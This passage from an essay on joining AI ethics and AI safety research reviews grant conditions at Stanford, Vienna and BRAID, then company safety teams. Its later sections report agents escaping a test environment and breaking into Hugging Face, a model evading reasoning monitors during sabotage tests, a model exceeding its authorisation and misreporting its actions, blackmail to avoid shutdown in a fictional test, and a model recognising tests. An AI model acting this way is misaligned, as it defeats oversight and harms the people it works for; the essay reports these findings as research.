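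They also disagreed about whose standards should apply. Some wanted separate groups of reviewers for each discipline, while one objected that this would recreate the divisions the conference was meant to overcome. One participant had heard people speak of engineers "with true disdain". Others worried that technology companies had too much influence over the conference, or that it drew people who care about social values away from mainstream computer science. If it does draw them away, the conference's success could make integration elsewhere less likely.

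### Competition or misunderstanding

One explanation for the gap between safety and ethics is that the two fields compete. Many ethics researchers argue that talk of human extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers make what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

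Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, argues that the conflict between the two fields rests mostly on misunderstandings. Häggström, a mathematician, says his sympathies lie mainly with safety. In a 2024 draft of the chapter, he points out that more attention for one field could either hurt or help the other. If a foundation has a fixed $10 million for AI risks, every extra dollar for safety is a dollar less for ethics. But if publicity about extreme risks leads the foundation to raise the total to $20 million, both fields may gain.

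Research on public opinion gives little support to the idea that concern about catastrophic AI risks competes directly with concern about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks became more worried that AI could cause a catastrophe, but not consistently less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. They rated the impact of present harms slightly lower in the second experiment, but the third did not reproduce this result.

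Häggström also cites a review suggesting that, after two prominent open letters about extreme risks in spring 2023, attention to AI ethics and resources for it grew during the rest of the year. ChatGPT was new and people were suddenly interested in every aspect of AI, so the letters may have had little to do with the growth. Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find the distraction argument largely unsupported, but they rely partly on the same review.

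None of this research tests how funders divide their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Competition for philanthropic money may be limited, because a donor who gives to prevent extinction might never have paid for research on biased hiring software. Competition is more plausible inside a company, where both kinds of researcher draw on the same budget. The decline in company research on bias fits this explanation, but it also fits a commercial one, since alignment makes a product easier to sell and a published study of its biases may make it harder.

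More of the hostility comes from ethics than from safety. Häggström expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but found that most such calls came from ethics. Similarly, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers as confrontational. Both shares are tiny, so the public quarrel poorly reflects how most researchers in either field spend their time.

Even if misunderstandings were cleared up, people would still disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity. Häggström thinks it could, but accepts that if he is wrong, there is a strong case for spending the money on other problems. He wants the two fields to unite against "accelerationists", who fear that caution and regulation will hold AI back. The ethicist Émile Torres distrusts that alliance, arguing that many safety researchers also want to build superintelligent AI and will join the accelerationists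 once they think it is safe. Häggström rejects this conclusion but concedes that the heads of leading AI companies endorse safety while racing to develop the technology. Safety donors also have financial ties to those companies, which is unlikely to reassure Torres.

Roytburg and Miller would rather change academic rules than wait for trust to develop. Among other things, they want conferences to create tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. The papers would be a shared deliverable that needs no new research grants, but a team could still meet the requirement with a token co-author.

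## AI grants that make collaboration a condition

A few funders of AI research build collaboration into their grants. Stanford University's AI institute withholds grants until applicants have answered questions about their project's social risks. A research fund in Vienna funds only teams that combine computing with the social sciences or humanities, and a British programme pairs arts and humanities researchers with outside organisations. The grants are tiny by AI industry standards, but Stanford has asked researchers whether its requirement changed their work, which few larger funders have done.

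### Stanford's funding gate

American universities have boards that approve research on human subjects, but under federal rules these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. If a computer scientist tests a hiring program on 40 volunteers, a board can ask how the volunteers will be protected, but not what the program will do to job applicants after companies buy it. Many AI projects have no human subjects and never come before a board.

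In 2020 Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review to deal with the risks these boards leave out. Its four faculty chairs come from computer science, political science, bioethics and philosophy. Michael Bernstein, the computer scientist, told the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) that their "one point of leverage" was the moment when researchers applied for internal funding. HAI, which gives out such funding, agreed not to release any until the applicants had completed the review.

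Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* describes the procedure. Applicants attach a short statement of their project's risks to society. HAI judges the proposals on merit, then sends the ones it wants to fund to a faculty panel from several disciplines. Over the next week or two, the panel comments on the statement, points out risks the applicants missed and may suggest collaborators. The applicants reply in writing and can promise further precautions. The panel then makes a recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

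The organisers want the panel to be "a coach, not a reviewer", and it has no veto. If the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's leadership decides, under the rules in Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, a template for applicants.

For each risk, applicants explain what could go wrong, what principle researchers in their field should follow, and how they have built that principle into the project. In one example from the template, the risk is that an employer could use software that senses people's behaviour for surveillance. The principle is that the people sensed should be in control, so the design keeps all data on the user's own device. The third answer matters most for integration because it commits the team to a technical decision.

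The funding condition can also change who does the research. In another example, a team designing an algorithm to allocate school places promises to add a principal investigator who understands the educational experiences of disadvantaged groups. A team that kept such a promise would go from consulting a panel for a fortnight to working jointly for the length of the grant.

### A proposal to predict toxic chemicals

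In a letter to NSF, the US science funder, Stanford HAI (2024) describes a team that wanted to build an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. After reading the template's examples, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to develop poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and to set up a way to monitor how people used it.

The panel encouraged the researchers to do more, because the tool would attract malicious users. They consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily went back to the panel for more advice. This prompted the review's staff and faculty to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

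The review required the researchers to write a statement and respond to the panel. They then chose to return, which led to a document that other teams could use, close to a shared output. It is unclear from the letter whether they built the monitoring they had promised, so a change to the technology is unconfirmed. The people who run the review also selected this case to show a federal agency.

### What researchers said about the first year

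In 2021, Bernstein and five colleagues published an evaluation of the first year, covering 41 proposals. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and gaps in whom the data represented. Stanford University reports that in surveys and interviews, 58% of researchers felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it.

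These percentages come from a small group. The 95% confidence interval for the first is 37% to 77%, which implies that about 26 people answered and 15 of them said yes. The unanimous willingness to return is weaker evidence of approval than it looks, because anyone who wanted another grant from HAI would have to go through the review again.

The 58% is also the researchers' own judgement, and an "influenced" design might have a new dataset or just a reworded paragraph. Still, around 11 people didn't credit the review with any influence when its organisers asked, which suggests that the others weren't simply being polite. The question was also a good one because it showed how often researchers thought the requirement had changed their plans. Genome Canada's evaluators didn't learn this because they asked about the quantity and quality of social research, and neither did the European Commission,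 which mostly counted partners and budgets.

The evaluation had no comparison group, and some of the 15 might have made the same changes after talking to a colleague. HAI could create one by asking every team to write down its research design before seeing the panel's comments and again at the end of the project. It could then ask the same of teams whose funders have no such review.

### The review since 2021

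By November 2024, the panel had worked with over 250 researchers and reviewed more than 160 proposals, which accounted for more than $67 million in research funding. The organisers record the subject of each proposal, the risks that researchers and panellists raise, and the precautions they propose. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, loss of privacy in 45%, and the exclusion of affected communities from the design in 26%.

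These figures measure what people discussed rather than what they changed. But the organisers have also recorded the precautions that teams promised, so they could check which teams on the older projects took them.

The review was still compulsory in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 one-year grants of up to $75,000 each. Proposals are limited to three pages, excluding references, and one of those pages is the statement of social risks. HAI also lists the panel's recommendation among its criteria for choosing projects. Under the procedure described earlier, the panel saw only proposals that had passed the merit review. If its opinion helps decide who wins, applicants have more reason to satisfy it, but also more reason to leave out a risk they don't know how to fix.

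Each winner must send HAI a final report within 30 days of the end of the project, covering findings, impact, future plans and publications. In the call, HAI does not ask winners to report on the precautions in their risk statement. Adding a question about these would take HAI almost no effort, and the answers would show much more about whether technical decisions changed than another opinion survey would.

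The panel talks to each team for only a week or two, so there is little collaboration that could continue after the grant ends. Researchers may keep the habit of asking for advice, as the toxicity team did. The Stanford Daily reported in 2023 that the board had also received requests to review projects outside the grant process, which is a good sign because no funding depended on those requests.

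The evidence that others have adopted the review is weaker. Stanford University (2023) said that other programmes and schools on campus were exploring it, and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. A company can easily borrow the review's questions, but it has made the review a condition of approval only if its reviewers can also delay a budget or a release.

In their 2024 letter, the organisers also urged NSF to adopt part of the idea by asking applicants how their work might harm society and judging the answers during its normal review of proposals. They acknowledged that this would take more time and expertise. They suggested adding one or two suitable reviewers to NSF's existing panels, which they thought might take less time than a separate process like Stanford's. This version would probably lose the exchange of comments that helped the toxicity team.

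### Do applicants just write what reviewers want?

The NSF requires grant applicants to describe the "broader impacts" of their work. But as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out, funders' criteria tend to refer to public benefit and the needs of society, so an applicant gains little by mentioning harm.

Evidence from AI conferences supports the objection. Several leading conferences have asked authors for a statement on ethics or social impact. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites studies in which researchers often left out required statements or wrote very little, treating the task as a formality. The researchers also tended to be optimistic about their work, possibly with reviewers' judgement in mind.

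At Stanford, a panel replies in writing to what researchers submit. Stanford HAI gives the example of researchers who propose a tool to help doctors make decisions. They recognise that doctors might rely on it too much, and promise that it will augment doctors' judgement and not replace it. That promise might be enough for a conference, but the Stanford panel might ask how the principle affects the tool's design, and whether patients with complicated illnesses would still get enough of the doctor's attention. A team would struggle to answer those questions with a general promise, although it could answer them with a plan that it never carries out.

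The template lists common risks beside example precautions, and an applicant in a hurry can copy them. Some of the 80% of projects that mention bias may do so for that reason, and a funder can't tell from the statement alone whether a team has thought hard about its risks. But the examples can also help applicants reflect, as the toxicity researchers discovered their most serious risk by reading them.

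Finding out would require following the research itself. Conferences have sometimes acted on ethical concerns. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made several acceptances conditional and rejected one paper on ethical grounds. But *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies of conference ethics looked at single rounds of review or at ethical practice in general, not at whether the reviews shaped the research. Stanford's survey did, so it is valuable even though it was small. The objection seems right about statements that nobody questions, but only partly right about Stanford's review, where some researchers clearly did more than they had to.

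### Vienna's mixed teams

The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) requires a longer collaboration. It has run several calls on "digital humanism", the idea that people should shape digital technology according to human and democratic values. WWTF's *Digitalisation* traces the programme to a 2019 study and a Vienna manifesto on the subject. WWTF held its first major call in 2020, asking computer scientists to work with researchers from the social sciences and humanities. Although WWTF is a single fund, its rule has the same effect as a joint call by two programmes.

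From the start, applicants had to show how they would help the partners collaborate, and WWTF considered these plans when judging proposals. For the 2026 round, WWTF's *ICT26 Digital Humanism / Key Facts* (2025) requires each project to have two or three principal investigators, who must between them cover computing and the social sciences or humanities. Projects last two to four years and can receive between €350,000 and €700,000, or slightly more with a partner in Lower Austria.

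The detailed rules in WWTF's *ICT26 Digital Humanism / Call Specifications* close some of the gaps that weaken other joint calls:

- **Timing.** Applicants must plan for both sides to contribute at every critical stage, from the choice of research question to the final output.
- **Assessment.** The jury treats interdisciplinary collaboration as a main criterion, and rejects proposals that miss the key requirements on scope, however good the science is.
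- **Subject.** Projects that mainly apply computing methods to questions in the social sciences or humanities do not qualify.

The 2026 Swedish joint call was looser on the last two points. Vienna's exclusion of such projects makes sense if the aim is to influence technology, because a programmer who builds a search tool for an archive may never have to think about the social effects of anything else they build.

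WWTF still allows one side to play the larger role if the subject justifies it, and applicants may not follow their collaboration plan. They can also have a language model write a convincing plan. WWTF asks them to declare substantial use of generative AI, such as for developing hypotheses, but they need not declare help with basic drafting. The jury therefore has to judge whether two people really intend to work together from a text that both may have put little effort into.

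### Who won in Vienna, and what came of it

The 2023 call received 60 short proposals, and 21 reached the second stage. According to WWTF's *Informations- und Kommunikationstechnologie 2023*, the fund chose six projects and gave them €3.5 million in total. Five were about trust in digital identity systems, rules for AI, linguistic diversity, the suppression of social media in authoritarian states, and algorithms for participatory budgeting. The sixth was an artistic project involving role-play with language models.

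The budgeting project is a good example of what the rule can achieve. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money, and an algorithm turns the votes into a list of projects. TU Wien, a technical university, reports that its computer scientist Jan Maly is working with Carolina Plescia, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, to study which algorithms citizens prefer. Suppose residents dislike a method that satisfies the most voters but gives one district most of the money. Maly would then have a reason to favour a different algorithm, and mathematics alone could not have given him that reason.

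Other partners started with more in common. Agata Ciabattoni, a logician at TU Wien, leads the project on rules for AI and is working with the philosopher John Horty of the University of Maryland. Horty is known for his work on the logic of obligation, so the two already shared a technical language. Their project could be excellent, but it is weak evidence that a funder can bring together researchers who don't already share one.

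WWTF's figures for 2023 cover applications, awards and euros. They show that joint work was planned and funded, but not whether it led to joint papers or changed anyone's algorithm. Fifty-four teams in that round had found partners across disciplines and outlined a joint project, but were not funded. If WWTF checked how many of them published together anyway, and compared them with the six winners, it would learn whether researchers needed the grant or only a prompt to find each other. The fairest comparison would be with the 15 teams that lost in the second stage, because the jury had thought well of them too.

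The 2026 round will leave even more teams that formed a partnership but received no grant. WWTF's *Open Calls* lists a total of €5 million and 73 short proposals. At the permitted project sizes, the money will pay for seven to 14 projects, leaving about 60 teams unfunded. WWTF expects to announce the winners in late December 2026.

Collaboration within projects did not automatically create links between them. Marta Sabou, who manages a doctoral college on digital humanism at WU Vienna, told the university that WWTF's funding calls had no overarching framework to bring the researchers together. The doctoral college, which WWTF funds and three universities run, began to provide one in October 2024, four years after the first call.

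The college is due to run until September 2029, according to WU Vienna, so it could keep some of the researchers in touch after their project grants end. WWTF strongly encourages winning teams to explore working with the college, but does not require their doctoral students to join. If many do, it will show some voluntary interest in the wider field, though their collaboration will still depend on WWTF's money. Counting the 2020 teams that have since won a joint grant from another funder would better test whether the partnerships last.

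### BRAID's fellowships

Britain's Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) programme relies on placements and persuasion. It runs from October 2022 to May 2029, according to UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*. The Arts and Humanities Research Council funds it, and Ewa Luger and Shannon Vallor direct it from the University of Edinburgh, in partnership with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. BRAID's *Bridging Responsible AI Divides* describes a £15.9 million investment over six years.

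BRAID fellows are the closest thing in the programme to embedded researchers. Carter reported in *New £2.4M Initiative Pairs Researchers, Firms for Responsible AI Use* that 17 fellowships had been launched, worth £2.4 million in total, or about £140,000 each. The fellows draw on fields such as data ethics, copyright law and digital design to help organisations with questions about responsible AI use. The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* lists seven more fellowships for 2025, awarded in partnership with BRAID, for researchers to support government departments and agencies.

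A fellowship commits the researcher to working with a partner but gives them no power over the partner's decisions. What they can influence depends largely on where they are placed. A copyright lawyer at a company that trains image generators might affect which pictures the company uses, while one at a government department is more likely to affect a consultation paper. The paper could matter more, but writing it would connect humanities research with policymaking rather than engineering. BRAID's aims include both kinds of connection, so a fellow could succeed on the programme's terms without meeting a technical team.

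The fellows have produced at least one shared output, *BRAID Researchers Response to the Call for input for EMRTD study* (Westenberger, Collett and colleagues, 2025), which five researchers wrote on their behalf. It gave evidence to a United Nations body on how AI affects cultural rights and the right to development. The response shows that BRAID has helped arts and humanities scholars work with one another, much as Genome Canada did for its social researchers, but it does not show that any of them changed an AI system.

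The launch announcements describe what the fellows were meant to do, so they don't show whether the placements worked. The host organisations could provide better evidence. If a company used its own money to keep a fellow on or hire another humanities researcher, that would be the most convincing sign that the collaboration had continued beyond the grant. BRAID could ask every host about this a year after the placement ends, including the hosts that lost interest.

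### When both sides share a programme

Another approach is to put technical and social researchers in one programme for several years, as the Dutch ELSA Labs and some of the US National AI Research Institutes do. The partners then have time to get used to working together, and the director can change the plan if one side is doing all the work. SynBERC had these advantages too, but its collaboration still broke down, so a shared budget does not guarantee integration.

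Responsible AI UK, a national research programme led by the computer scientist Gopal Ramchurn, has by its own estimate won at least £3 million in follow-on funding from other sources (RAi UK, 2025). This suggests that some of the research will continue with outside funding.

However, follow-on funding is only indirect evidence of lasting integration. A £500,000 grant adds the same amount to the total whether it goes to an engineer working alone or to an engineer and a sociologist working together. The programme could distinguish the two cases by listing the investigators on each new grant and checking whether they had worked together on the original one.

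## Ethics, safety and product teams inside AI companies

An AI company employs the people who build a model, those who test its safety and those who study its effects on society, so its chief executive can tell them to cooperate. But they still have different managers, budgets and goals, and a product manager whose promotion depends on a launch has little reason to welcome a colleague who wants to postpone it.

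### Two teams that closed

Microsoft once had an ethics and society team that helped designers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven, and that Microsoft had then closed it during wider job cuts. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company, but lost the ethics staff who worked most closely with designers.

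OpenAI's Superalignment team was meant to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. OpenAI announced the team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. That was four times the share that the US genome institute reserves for ethics research. But half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received this allocation. It got far less, through an ordinary computing budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

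Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI was dissolving the team and moving its work into broader research. Unlike the genome programme's 5%, which Congress had written into law, OpenAI's promise was an internal commitment, and the researchers who depended on it could do little except complain or leave.

### How ethics staff persuade product teams

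In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied how people in ethics jobs at technology companies manage to get their work done. They interviewed 25 people for 30 to 70 minutes each and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Most interviewees were current or former ethics staff, but four worked in machine learning without an ethics role.

Product teams were mostly friendly, but the ethics staff usually had no authority to require changes, so they relied on diplomacy. One found out which members of a team had the most influence before presenting his results. Another worried about messaging engineers too often. A third, called Kate in the study, told teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product," and rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics".

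This approach worked best when a team consulted the ethics staff while it was still designing the product. But teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before launch, when a serious change would mean missing a deadline. Engineers also had numerical targets for revenue or monthly users, while ethics staff struggled to express fairness as a number. One intern had to find evidence that a platform would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its users down, but he never saw any that was strong enough.

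Frequent reorganisations made persuasion harder, because ethics staff lost the colleagues they had spent months winning over. One intern had three bosses in three months.

Working for the same company did not even guarantee contact between teams. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ethics staff who did succeed often took a personal risk. An interviewee called Dave, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw no protection for himself.

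Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many refused to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the study cannot show how common these problems were. It also describes the industry before the rush to release chatbots. Its explanation is still convincing because it accounts for the successes as well as the failures. Persuasion can improve a product when the engineer is sympathetic and has time. It is much less likely to keep AI out of a feature altogether, which several interviewees thought was sometimes the right answer.

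### Who can delay a release

Since then, the leading companies have written release frameworks that give safety staff a more formal role. A framework lists dangerous abilities a model might have, sets a threshold for each, and specifies the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In principle, a safety researcher whose test shows that a model has crossed a threshold no longer has to persuade the product manager to add safeguards.

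Executives usually make the final decision on whether to release a model. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive decided together with a "responsible scaling officer". Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a company governance body to approve a written safety case before a model that had crossed a threshold could be generally released. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the executives in charge of AI governance received test results and a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders also decide on releases, but in 2024 the company gave a board committee the authority to delay a release over safety concerns.

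A company can also rewrite its own rules. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. A university team under Stanford's ethics review cannot change its rules this way, because someone else controls the grant.

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. In February 2026 the company confirmed that it had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a successor to Superalignment, after 16 months (*OpenAI 2024-2025*, 2026). In July it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

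The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) compares the two accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says that they all report to Jain. Constantin objects that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. But a biologist who works beside the people training a model may hear about a problem sooner. Ali and colleagues' interviews suggest a more immediate problem, since every reorganisation breaks working relationships.

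In March 2026 Anthropic grouped its societal-impacts researchers, its economists and the team that tests models for dangerous abilities in a new unit, the Anthropic Institute. This made research on society more prominent, but did not in itself connect it more closely to the training of Claude, the company's AI model.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, decided to concentrate on more practical problems. Their leader, Neel Nanda, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The company's safety researchers also work directly on models' behaviour. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 14 of their publications, including tests of whether models can act stealthily and a method for making them less likely to flatter users.

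### GPT-6 Astra, from first tests to release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows a framework in use. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its largest training runs, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring.

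Early in August, staff tested Astra's hacking skills and consulted experts. They concluded that they could not rule out "Critical" ability, the highest level in the framework. As OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
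- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The framework requires safeguards at this level even when only OpenAI's own staff use the model. The company therefore stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model acted as an agent, including during training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested this might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

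Several groups then contributed to the decision. Evaluators gave Astra a public test of exploiting known flaws, and it scored 100%. They suspected it had seen some of the answers during training, so they built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra again did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Security experts also set it to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirms that Astra had reached the Critical level.

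Other staff changed the model and the systems around it. They trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests where attackers tried to trick it into helping with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. They also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had held back until stricter safety requirements for the training environment were in place.

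OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Safety evidence had delayed training, changed what the model learned and restricted who could use it, so this case clearly shows the fourth degree of integration. A written threshold helped because staff could point to a rule the company had already accepted. But OpenAI set the threshold itself, ran most of the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. The Hugging Face break-in had just shown its managers what a failure looked like, and they might have been less patient without it.

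### What a system card contributes

In a system card, a company reports how it tested a model, what it found and what safeguards it added. Teams produce it together because no one team can write it alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hacking, protection of teenagers, health advice, resistance to trick requests and the model's tendency to exceed its instructions. It also includes tests done with an outside company, Gray Swan.

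Staff who contribute to the card have to put their results in one place, where outsiders can question them. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training, and how the test based on the Hugging Face break-in related to that training. This matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere. OpenAI added that seeing no failures in the tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

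But a company can publish a troubling result and release the model anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's monitors check this reasoning for signs of trouble, but Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without being detected when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI judged that other evidence outweighed this, since Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The system card was published on the day of the release, so outsiders could not use it to argue for a delay.

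The overview's seven main points cover hacking, misuse, the model's obedience to restrictions and dangerous conversations, and include protections for users under 18. None concerns discrimination, employment or who benefits from the technology, and the framework has no threshold for these subjects either. A fairness researcher who finds a problem in these areas may have to rely on persuasion, as Ali and colleagues' interviewees did, while a colleague who finds a dangerous hacking skill can invoke a rule.

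### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's safety staff had a clearer success on 28 September, when the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because, in its words, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human assistance.

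According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), Jain said that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions honestly. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes the decision as a delay rather than a cancellation, and says it followed concerns from OpenAI's researchers.

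In either case, safety staff stopped a product that the company wanted to sell, two months after OpenAI had put them under a research executive. This counts against the view that the merger had made them powerless. But caution was easier for OpenAI because it had launched GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, and customers could keep using that. It also had a commercial reason to stop the product, since few companies want to pay for an agent that uses their software without permission and then lies about it. A harder test of the safety staff's power would be a model that customers loved but that harmed other people.

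### A constitution that became training data

Anthropic has made ethical writing part of its training process. Claude's constitution, discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), is a 20,000-word document about the values and character that the company wants Claude to have. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, leads the company's work on Claude's personality. Anthropic uses the constitution both when Claude learns from written examples and when it learns by trial and reward. A university philosopher who writes about honesty, by contrast, has to hope that an engineer reads the article.

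*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such material changes what Claude does. Askell is one of its 11 authors, alongside researchers in alignment and interpretability. Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, is another.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* starts from the results of a fictional scenario in which Claude, working as a company's email agent, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The demonstration was meant for policymakers, but it also gave engineers a problem to fix.

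Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training. That training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and had not covered situations where the model could use tools and act on its own. They tried different kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional situations, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

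| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The most interesting result came from the last set of examples, in which a person asks Claude for advice, perhaps because breaking a rule would help them reach a reasonable goal, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer. Claude has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own. Yet training on these examples worked as well as training on a set 28 times as large that closely imitated the test, and it did better on a separate, broader check of Claude's behaviour.

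Anthropic used the constitution to produce this advice. Researchers divided it into sections, and Claude used the sections to write difficult questions and draft answers. Claude then reread each conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it more closely. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

The constitution may not account for the whole difference, because rewriting may improve an answer whatever guidance the writer has. Kutasov and colleagues did not report a version in which Claude revised its answers using a different ethical text, or with a simple instruction to make them better. Their results are good evidence that explaining the reasons for good behaviour works better than just demonstrating it, but they do not show that the reasons have to be Askell's.

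In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Many showed an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers suspected that this emphasis on psychological health mattered, but acknowledged that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

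### How far the lessons carry over

The benefits of the constitution training lasted through a later stage of reward-based training. But Kutasov and colleagues chose tasks for that stage that were meant to make the model less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. A tougher test would be a long period of training on coding or mathematics, where the model is rewarded for correct answers.

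OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less benefit from a related method. The researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The effects of the bad documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On realistic tests of conversation and independent work, models trained on the good documents scored similarly to those trained on the bad ones. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that Anthropic's method will work elsewhere.

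Anthropic's experience also shows that a perfect score can mislead. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model almost stopped blackmailing people. In unfamiliar situations, however, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better at recognising tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the model's misbehaviour score unexpectedly fell to zero, and how Anthropic's interpretability team helped colleagues audit the model before its release by altering its internal activity to make it less aware of being tested. An outside team would have found this very difficult, because it required access to the internals of an unreleased model.

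Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, did not fully understand why some of the methods worked, and could not rule out catastrophic behaviour in situations they had not tested. They call aligning superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem" and say it remains to be seen whether their methods will continue to scale.

Even so, integration has happened. Anthropic has used the methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, so ethical writing has repeatedly changed a technical process.

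### Access and independence

Anthropic's experiments and OpenAI's tests both support the claim that in-house teams integrate better. The companies' staff could examine a model before anyone else used it, change its training and check the result within weeks. In Collingridge's terms, they had access while the technology was still easy to change. An academic who waited for the release would have been too late to do any of this.

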